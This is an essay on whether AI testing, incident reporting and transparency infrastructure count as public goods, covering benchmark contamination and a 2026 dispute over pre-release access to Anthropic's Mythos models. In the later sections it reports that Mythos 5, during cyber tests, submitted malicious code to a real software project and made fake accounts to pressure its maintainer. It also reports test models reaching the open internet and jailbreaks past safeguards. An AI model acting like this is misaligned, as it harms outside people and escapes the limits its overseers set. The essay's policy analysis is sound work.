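# Is AI transparency and monitoring infrastructure a public good, nationally and internationally?

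## Public goods and the parts of AI monitoring

AI monitoring means finding out what AI systems can do and what they have done. Developers test their own models. Governments, universities, charities and private firms also test them, collect reports of accidents and misuse, and study how people use AI once it is on the market. The monitoring infrastructure consists of the people, tools, data, legal duties and channels through which outsiders learn these things. Much of the effort goes into monitoring frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

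The findings of AI monitoring often help people who paid nothing towards them. If testers find a flaw in a model and publish it, they warn every hospital and bank that uses the model. Economists study such cases using the theory of public goods, which explains how a group can go without something that every member wants and the group could easily afford. Whether the theory fits AI monitoring affects who should pay for it and whether one country can rely on monitoring by others.

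### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, with a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy without reducing Bob's enjoyment. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it, but a streetlight is not, because a householder who pays for one cannot stop the neighbours from using its light.

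Together the two properties give four types of good.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: street lighting |

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning no one can be kept from using it. A club good is non-rival among its members but closed to everyone else. A film at a cinema is one example, since a full house can watch it as well as a single viewer can, but only people with tickets get in. A common-pool good is rival but non-excludable, like a fishery where anyone with a boat can fish and each catch leaves fewer fish for others. Whether a good is public does not depend on who supplies it. A bed in a state hospital is a private good because only one patient can use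 it at a time and the hospital decides who does.

The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954 (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). He defined them by non-rivalry, and another economist, Richard Musgrave, paired this with excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, dates the two-part definition to 1969 and the four-way table to a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave.

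The lines in the table are less firm than they look, because excludability depends on law, technology and choice as well as on the good itself. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio, until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a suggestion that public supply may itself make a good public, because nobody has a reason to invent a way of excluding people from something the government supplies free of charge.

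A pure public good is equally available to every member of a community, and serving one more person costs nothing. Few goods fully meet this standard, which *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls "highly restrictive". Whether a good is public also depends on which community is meant, since a good can be available to everyone in a country but closed to everyone outside it. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan does nothing for Californians, national defence covers one country, and measures against climate change help nearly everyone. Economists therefore distinguish between local, national and global public goods, and call a good global if it benefits most of the world.

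### How much to supply, and why groups fall short

With a private good, the sensible rule is to produce another loaf as long as somebody values it at more than it costs to bake. A public good calls for a different sum, because a single unit serves everybody at once. Samuelson's condition is to go on supplying the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals its marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

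MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to person 1, MB₂ is what it is worth to person 2, and so on for all *n* people. MC is the cost of producing that unit.

Suppose that ten states would each gain 3 from an evaluation of a new AI model, and that the evaluation costs 20. Together they would gain 30, which is 10 more than the cost. But a state that paid for the evaluation alone would lose 17, so none would do it. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 2 and come out 1 ahead.

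Further evaluations of the same model would presumably teach less. If a second is worth 2.5 to each state, a third 2 and a fourth 1.5, the combined benefits of the four evaluations are 30, 25, 20 and 15. Under Samuelson's condition, the states should stop after the third, whose combined benefit of 20 equals its cost. If each of the ten states considered only its own gain, none would pay for even one evaluation.

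Sharing the cost is vulnerable to free-riding, which means benefiting from a good that others pay for while contributing less than one's benefit would justify. If nine states go ahead without the tenth, each of them pays about 2.2, while the tenth pays nothing and gains 3. Paying its share would have left the tenth with a net gain of only 1, and every other state has the same incentive not to pay.

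In this example, the evaluation can still happen if up to three states free-ride. The other seven would pay about 2.86 each for a benefit of 3, so they would still come out slightly ahead. If a fourth state free-rides, the remaining six would have to pay 3.33 each, which is more than the benefit, so the evaluation would not happen. A state therefore has a reason to pay if it knows its share is needed to reach seven, but not if it expects seven others to pay. Since every state would rather be one of the three that don't pay, they may argue over who pays and never fund the evaluation.

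In the harsher textbook version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If both pay half, each gains 25. If one pays for the whole station, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Refusing is now the better choice whatever the other person does, because gaining 100 beats gaining 25 if the other pays, and getting nothing beats losing 50 if the other refuses. So both refuse, and the station never goes on air, even though sharing the cost would have left each of them better off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

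Which version is closer to real life depends partly on how many states contribute. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear statement in English of the free-riding argument in a 1939 footnote by Musgrave, who reasoned that when many people contribute, one person who pays less makes no noticeable difference to the supply and so provokes no reprisals. Ten states are few enough to notice who has not paid, but they would still have difficulty working out what each should pay. If a state's payment depends on its benefit, a state that gains 3 has a reason to declare that it gains only 1, and nobody can easily check what an evaluation of an AI model is worth to a government. The example also assumes that money from any state helps to buy the evaluation, whereas the supply of some goods depends on the smallest or the largest contribution.

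Companies face a related problem. A spillover is a benefit or harm that reaches people who took no part in the decision that caused it, and much of the harm from AI is a spillover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The harm falls on the victim and does not appear in the developer's accounts, so the developer has too little reason to look for such harms and reduce them. For outside testers, the spillovers are benefits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as "shared measurement infrastructure" on which developers, customers, investors and regulators all rely, and observes that evaluators do not usually earn in proportion to the value they create for these users.

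That is good evidence of spillovers, but it does not settle whether evaluation is a public good, because any type of good can have spillovers. Honey, for example, is a private good, even though the bees that make it also pollinate the orchard next door.

### The seven parts of the infrastructure

Published disclosures are the documents in which developers describe their models, the tests they ran and the precautions they took. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer issues alongside a new model. Developers write some of these documents by choice and others because the law requires it. Outsiders occasionally contribute. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards. But many details that bear on safety and security are legitimately confidential, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and readers would need expert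 help to interpret them anyway.

Evaluation tools are the question sets, simulated tasks and software used to test a model and score what it does. University groups and independent laboratories build many of them, developers build their own, and governments now build some too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives away its testing software, Inspect.

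A question set is of little use without evaluators' capacity, meaning the skilled people, computing power, money and time that testing takes. Government institutes such as AISI have some of this capacity, and private and charitable organisations have much of the rest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) lists METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, alongside the biosecurity group SecureBio and the large cybersecurity and audit firms. It argues that the expertise exists but that no system requires and rewards independent testing. The literature review in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that evaluators cluster in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are consistently under-represented. Evaluators in a few rich countries may be enough to check the leading developers and still leave regulators in countries such as Kenya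 or Bangladesh without access to the expertise they need.

Pre-release testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer makes it available, requires access that can range from sending the model questions over the internet to studying its internal workings and the developer's own test results. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes, and researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats. In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testing before release still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Testers who rely on developers for access have a reason to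 stay on good terms with them.

Incident reports are accounts that developers or users give to an authority or the public about harm or unintended behaviour by an AI system. Civil-society organisations keep public databases of incidents, which they fill mostly from news stories and other open sources (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). Governments run official reporting channels and can require companies to use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlines a mixed design, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from the businesses and people who use their models.

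Compulsory reporting matters most for near-misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, because they rarely reach the newspapers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says developers are unlikely to share near-misses that could damage their reputation, however much they are encouraged to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to the end of August 2026, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

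Companies learn far more from everyday use than from incidents. Usage data gathered after release show who uses a model, in which industries and places, and for what purposes, such as screening job applicants or running part of a power grid. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), the cloud companies and developers that host models can see which businesses use them and how heavily, and the makers of applications can see what people do with them. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, governments and researchers mostly relied on surveys and estimates of web traffic, because companies had competitive and customer privacy reasons not to share their data. The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to track. Stein and colleagues point out that when individuals run these models on their own machines, no single company has the data to share.

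Finally, records of chips and large data centres show who owns the computing power that frontier models need, and where it is. Chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre owners have the exact figures. Governments collect some of them through export licences and planning permits, and independent researchers estimate others from public evidence. These estimates can reach many readers through publications such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes its figures for the cost of training AI models from one such research group, Epoch AI.

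### Where the question comes from

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) leaves open what kind of good "AI transparency and monitoring systems" are. It lists this as a question for future research, along with whether such systems work differently within a country and across the world, given how much standards and capabilities vary between countries. Several international statements had by then described AI safety as a global public good. The paper's sixteen co-authors came from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere.

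Blomquist and colleagues argue that knowledge about safety often behaves like a public good, while the computing power, funding and specialist talent that produce it are rival and excludable. AI monitoring includes both, which is a reason to doubt that all of it can be classified the same way. For example, a system card on a public website is a public good, while a week of an expert tester's time is a private one.

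Later writers have mostly applied the term to one part at a time, and not always with the same meaning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses it for incident data that have been anonymised and pooled. It also argues that developers are unlikely to report near-misses voluntarily, so at least some of these data will become a public good only if the law requires companies to disclose them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends that governments recognise evaluation infrastructure as a public good and fund it as they fund national measurement laboratories. That is a view about who should pay, and it may well be right. But governments can fund goods of all four types, and a tester paid by the government still cannot work on two evaluations at once.

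A small state that believed all AI monitoring was a public good might decide to spend nothing and wait for others' results. It would get the system cards but not the findings of a confidential test that another government ran on an unreleased model, and it might not learn that the test had taken place.

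## Does one user's use leave as much for others?

Another country can use some parts of the monitoring infrastructure and leave almost as much for everyone else, and evaluation software is the clearest case. The documentation for AISI's testing software, *Inspect*, describes three components of each evaluation. A dataset holds the questions, along with the right answers or guidance for marking. A solver puts the questions to the model, and can also have it reason step by step or use tools such as a web browser. A scorer then marks the output, either by comparing text or by using a second model. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to work out where she will look for it. The dataset stores this question with the answer "pantry", the solver puts it to the model, and the scorer checks the reply.

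Anyone can install Inspect for free with a single command, and run the same test on models from different developers by changing little more than the model's name. AISI released the software in May 2024. According to AISI, by June 2026 it had more than 240 contributors and a companion library offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research and METR build their tests on it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that several national institutes do too.

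If Kenya's evaluators download Inspect, Britain's copy will work as well as it did before, and the only extra cost will be that of sending one more file over the internet. Inspect is therefore non-rival, even though it was expensive to write. AISI would have spent the same amount writing it for one user or a thousand.

Help with the software is rivalrous, because an hour that a maintainer spends on one user's problem is an hour lost to the others. During a three-month trial, Apollo Research's staff often got answers from Inspect's developers within minutes or hours, and many features they asked for arrived the next morning. A small team can look after a few demanding users this well, but presumably not a few hundred. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says that one drawback of giving up an in-house tool is that outside maintainers may have other priorities. Blomquist and colleagues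 are right that people can share open evaluation tools widely "without losing value" and that the tools need active maintenance, but only the first is a case of non-rivalry.

Written guidance needs less support. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a free guide to the equipment and working methods used with a tool like Inspect. It covers the testing framework, ways to contain untrusted code, a controlled connection to the companies that supply models, the researchers' working platform, and the computing needed to run the largest open-weight models. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation had been developing much of this from scratch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also has a free guide. Its *Best Practice* (2026) shows outside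 evaluators how to choose, run and debug automated tests. One person's reading of either guide leaves just as much for others, but readers still need their own staff and computers to follow the advice.

### People, computing power and time

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. If so, a government that wants to borrow expert testers has few places to ask. The testers' time is also rival, since hours spent on one task are unavailable for another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and note that doing less pre-release testing would free capacity for other work. Security work draws on the same people. After AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026, several of its teams worked on tightening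 its own defences, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Computing power is rival too, since a chip running one test is not available for another. The cost of a test varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 a run. These covered nine models and nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. But testing a single frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

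Long tasks account for much of the expense. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and the developer or cloud company usually charges by the token. AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. So going from a minute to an hour multiplies the expert's time by 60 and the agent's tokens by roughly a thousand.

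An institute could test more models on a fixed budget by using less computing for each, but the results would be less accurate. AISI found that modest limits on computing can make models look less capable than they are, for example at cyberattacks. Evaluators can save some money by repeating a test only where the result is still uncertain, an approach AISI has been studying.

Pre-release tests also have a deadline, which turns a shortage of people into a queue that some models never reach the front of. Suppose an institute has two teams, a test occupies one team for three weeks, and developers give outsiders three weeks with each model before releasing it. If a new model arrives every two weeks on average, the work calls for 1.5 teams at a time, so two teams look sufficient. But some releases will bunch together. If models arrive at random, the share that arrive while both teams are busy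 follows from a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges:

(a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2)

Here *a* is the average demand, measured in teams. With *a* at 1.5, about 31 per cent of the models would go on sale without a test, even though each team would be idle almost half the time. If a second government then asks the institute to test some models on its behalf, and this raises *a* to 2, the share of missed models rises to 40 per cent, so the second government's use leaves less for the first.

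In practice a team might start late and run a shorter test, which would produce poorer evidence instead of none. Hiring a third team would cut the missed share from 31 to about 13 per cent at the original demand. But a government cannot train expert evaluators in the three weeks before a release, and few outsiders get access to a model before its release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

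Once a team has shown that a model can break into a certain kind of network, any number of governments can read the result. But they compete over which model the team tests next, and for which dangers. A country worried about how a model behaves in Swahili may find the experts busy testing its hacking skills in English.

### Test questions

Like software, test questions can be copied for free, but they can become less useful when copies end up in the text that models learn from. Developers train a language model to predict huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test question with its answer, the model may later give the answer from memory. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would handle a new question of the same kind. Researchers call this contamination.

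*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes four ways benchmark material can get into a model's training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files while gathering web pages. They may also collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. The question-and-answer collections they use to refine a model may include similar material. And some may add the test deliberately to raise their scores. Honest developers cannot easily rule out the first three. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that training data are so vast, and developers process them so many times, that it is hard to guarantee they contain no benchmark question or close variant.

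In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested four publicly available base models for contamination. Base models have learned to continue text, but developers have not yet refined them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote further questions from the same benchmark, in order and with the correct answers, though none of these had been in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it exactly, including any answer options and the reference answer, apart from capitalization and spacing. They repeated this for 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's ordinary scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

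| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Baidu's model reproduced nearly all of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The correction moved the model from first place to last.

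This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the tests, but weaker evidence that it belongs in last place. The model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having memorized them, but the correction gives it no credit for those. The matching rule also misses paraphrases, so the other models may have benefited from leaked questions that the researchers did not detect. Nobody can recover the true ranking from these questions, which is a loss to everyone who wanted to compare the four models, including the developers who kept their training data cleaner.

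Publication does not always ruin a test. For three of the 20 benchmarks, none of the four models reproduced any complete question with its answer. Contamination can also inflate scores without changing how the models rank, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

Asking a model a test question does not use the question up. A hundred laboratories could give HumanEval to a hundred models, and it would measure as much as before, provided nobody trained on it. Wide use damages a test indirectly. A popular test generates more discussions and worked solutions that can end up in training data, and a high score on it is worth more, so developers have a stronger reason to prepare for it. They can do so without using the actual questions. Qin and colleagues gave two AI agents 89 programming tasks from a familiar benchmark, then versions with slightly altered requirements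 or starting code. One agent's success rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and the other's from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, but drops of this size suggest that part of the original scores came from familiarity. Test questions are therefore non-rival among people who only measure with them, but anyone who trains on them makes them less useful to those people.

Canada's industry ministry (ISED) proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators keep some of each test secret. It adds that they would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Some evaluators put a distinctive string of characters in their published tests to make contamination easier to detect, but this cannot reliably keep the questions out of training data.

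When a test is secret, outsiders cannot repeat it or look for faulty questions, so they have to trust whoever holds it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's questions by hand where they can, and to consider whether others have already published results on it for comparison. Both are difficult with a secret test. If only the holder can run the test, everyone who wants a model tested also has to wait their turn for the holder's staff. Secrecy does not fully prevent leaks either, because to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there.

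Another remedy is to keep writing new questions. *Uncheatable Eval* describes benchmarks that regularly add recent questions and programming problems, though it warns that recent publication alone does not prove a test is clean. Everyone can see the old questions, but somebody has to keep paying for new ones, because a neglected set may start giving misleading results. Evaluation software such as Inspect also needs upkeep, but a neglected copy will still run old tests.

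### Goods that gain from more users

Some parts of the infrastructure become more useful to existing users when others adopt them. Some economists call such goods anti-rival. Before Apollo Research adopted the Inspect framework, its staff found it "quite painful" to convert their tests into the software that their partners used. If ten teams each use a different format, 45 pairs of teams might need to convert tests for each other. If all ten agree on one format, each team converts its tests once. An eleventh team would add ten more pairs in the first case but only one conversion in the second, after which it could exchange tests with everyone. Apollo Research expects the benefits to compound as more developers adopt the same framework.

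New users may also improve the software. METR built its own platform on top of Inspect, opened it to others, and contributes code to help Inspect handle larger tests. Even a user who contributes nothing enlarges the group with which others can share tests, so free-riding is less of a worry than with the evaluations that ten states had to fund together. The difficulty comes at the start, when a format has few users and people have little reason to choose it. AISI overcame this by funding a good tool before many people used it. Even then, Apollo Research estimated that moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks.

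The more people use the same software to score tests, the more results a bug in it can distort, and comparing those results will not reveal the bug. Each new set of published results makes a benchmark more useful for comparison, but the attention also makes contamination more likely.

Incident databases benefit more from contributors than from readers. Suppose a hospital finds that an AI scheduling agent has deleted a day's appointments. Alone, the event looks like a fluke, but if four other hospitals report the same thing to the same database, the developer has a pattern to investigate. With 100 reports there are 4,950 pairs that might match, and with 200 there are 19,900, so doubling the reports roughly quadruples the chances to spot a connection. The gains eventually diminish, because the fiftieth report of a known fault adds little information. They also depend on contributors describing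 events in compatible ways.

One person's use of the database usually leaves as much for others. An exception is a reader who wants to copy an attack. For this reason, ISED advises evaluators not to publish details of their adversarial tests that could help people misuse a model. The same reasoning applies to reports of how someone got past a model's safeguards.

Reading an incident database is non-rival, because a country that consults other countries' reports leaves those reports just as available to everyone else. But the database is less complete if that country doesn't report its own incidents. If its hospitals have seen a scheduling fault that also affects other countries, those countries may take longer to find the fault without its reports.

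## Who can be kept out?

A government can keep a test report secret even though one more reader would cost it almost nothing. A non-rival good can therefore be excludable, and whether it is excludable often depends on what people decide to do with it. The law may require a tester to publish a report, a contract may forbid publication, or the few people who know about the report may say nothing.

Whether a developer can keep people from using its AI model depends on whether it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and outsiders reach them through an account, which the developer can refuse. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

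### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI had tested several of Anthropic's most capable models before their release. One of these, Mythos, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of a preview version. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in their own systems.

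Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but only to some US organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. That same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

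On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report on 25 September. A senior US official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

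Whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the request prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. That fits Anthropic's remark about working with the US government, but when the story broke, the company had given no public reason for leaving AISI out.

AISI responded mildly. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and pointed to its test of GPT-6 Astra (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). AISI had no legal power to demand the model, so a public quarrel might have damaged goodwill without gaining anything.

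The test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the US official's claim about "every" model, unless US agencies went first and AISI used whatever time was left. But going second can prevent AISI from testing a model before release, even if nobody refuses it access. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. If US agencies used 25 of those days before letting AISI begin, AISI would have five days left, too few for a test that takes three weeks.

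On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the change allows American developers to give AISI early access without running afoul of the administration, but does not require them to do so.

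### Who decides the membership

Pre-release access is a club good. Several testers can study the same model without making it less useful to one another. AISI and the US government both tried to get past the safeguards of the previous version, Mythos 5, before Anthropic launched it in June, Quartz reported. Access can become crowded, because every tester uses computing power. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120 in the spring, a US official objected partly because the company might not have enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But a few government testers add little to the load from customers, and the White House did not mention crowding when it explained the September request.

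Developers originally chose which partners could use their restricted cybersecurity models. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed the US government's approval for their partner lists, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

A company that has seen the US government issue both requests and orders may treat them much the same. In June the government had used legally binding export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that this showed the government could compel what it had presented as voluntary. It adds that developers have commercial reasons to cooperate, since being a trusted partner of the US government can help them win contracts.

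Britain could only ask for access, and the answers varied. When it sought an exemption from the June controls, a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". Britain's lobbying apparently worked in October, which counts against his forecast, since the reported restriction on AISI lasted only weeks. But Britain regained access because another government changed its mind, and that government could still withdraw it.

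### The model, the findings and the protection

AISI lost access to a model. People can also be denied the findings about a model, or the protection that follows when others act on those findings. A bank in Nairobi, for example, may never use Mythos but may still read a report on the attacks Mythos can carry out. The bank may also benefit from a repair to its software without reading the report.

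The developer and its home government can exclude people from **the model**, but how hard this is depends on whom they want to keep out. Anthropic could exclude AISI by not giving it access. The export controls of 12 June were much harder to apply. They barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both products for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July.

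Excluding a single institute also does harm, though the harm is easier to overlook. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If he is right and the United States keeps AISI out, it may miss flaws in models that its own companies and agencies use. RUSI also expects countries that lose access to invest in their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese.

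Exclusion may also fail against the countries that worry Washington most. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a ban works better against allies, who ask for access, than against hostile countries, which can steal the models.

**The findings** are initially known only to whoever did the test and whoever they have told. A developer can make confidentiality a condition of access, a government can classify a report, and a tester can decide not to publish. Keeping others out is easy before publication and nearly impossible afterwards, because readers can copy a report and pass it on. A report shared in confidence also becomes harder to keep secret as more governments receive it, because any of them can leak it.

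People without access to a model can still learn a good deal about it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) examined what Mythos 5 did during cybersecurity tests in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attempt caused no real-world harm. Most readers of the analysis could not have used Mythos 5 themselves.

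Denying a tester access to a model also denies the results to everyone who would have read them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the public had no AISI evaluation of it. Others may have tested the model thoroughly, but readers had to rely on what those testers and Anthropic chose to disclose. Once a report exists, withholding it from a reader saves the tester almost nothing. In the earlier example of ten states, each state that could not see the report would lose its gain of 3, and the evaluation would cost as much as before. Secrecy can be worth this loss only if it prevents some harm or protects something of value.

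**The protection** is often the hardest of the three to withhold. The US government imposed the June controls after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If the technique could have helped an attacker, the filter made every potential victim a little safer, including people who had never heard of Fable 5. Anthropic could not have withheld that benefit from foreigners without letting someone use the technique against them. The filter also blocked more of users' harmless requests during routine programming than before.

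Other protection is easier to limit to particular companies. A company in Project Glasswing can use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own software, which doesn't protect a competitor that uses different software. But if the flaw is in a browser that both companies use, the browser's maker will normally send the repair to all its users.

The White House tried to get American systems protected first by controlling access to models. That can work where a power company or hospital needs time to repair its own systems, but it works less well where Americans depend on foreign banks and suppliers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash, and weakens the evidence needed to deal with one.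 iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports a similar complaint, that the June controls put defenders at a disadvantage by limiting access. These objections don't rule out a short head start for American agencies, but they become stronger the longer it lasts.

### The case for keeping people out

Trusted testers often get more access than ordinary users. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure what a model can do without them. Each additional tester with this kind of access adds another place where a thief might break in or a test might go wrong. AISI's July tests went wrong, and a government could reasonably hesitate to let more institutes run similar ones.

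Developers make such mistakes too. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, as The Next Web reported. The danger is a reason to demand strict security from every tester, but a weaker reason to choose testers by nationality, unless the foreign ones are less secure or their governments might misuse what they learn.

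A detailed report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or how its safeguards work, and competitors could copy the methods without paying for the research. If developers expected to lose their secrets this way, they would probably let in fewer testers. But the developer usually decides what counts as secret, and can easily describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive.

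Some findings are dangerous to publish. If testers publish the exact wording that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, others can use it before the developer fixes the problem.

A summary can often convey the result without the dangerous detail. AISI's April finding, that Mythos completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, is enough to tell a bank regulator that AI models can carry out long attacks and that they often fail. It does not teach anyone how to carry out the attack. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a similar approach to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

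- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily someone else could find it

A government could learn from the scores that a jailbreak was serious without seeing the jailbreak itself.

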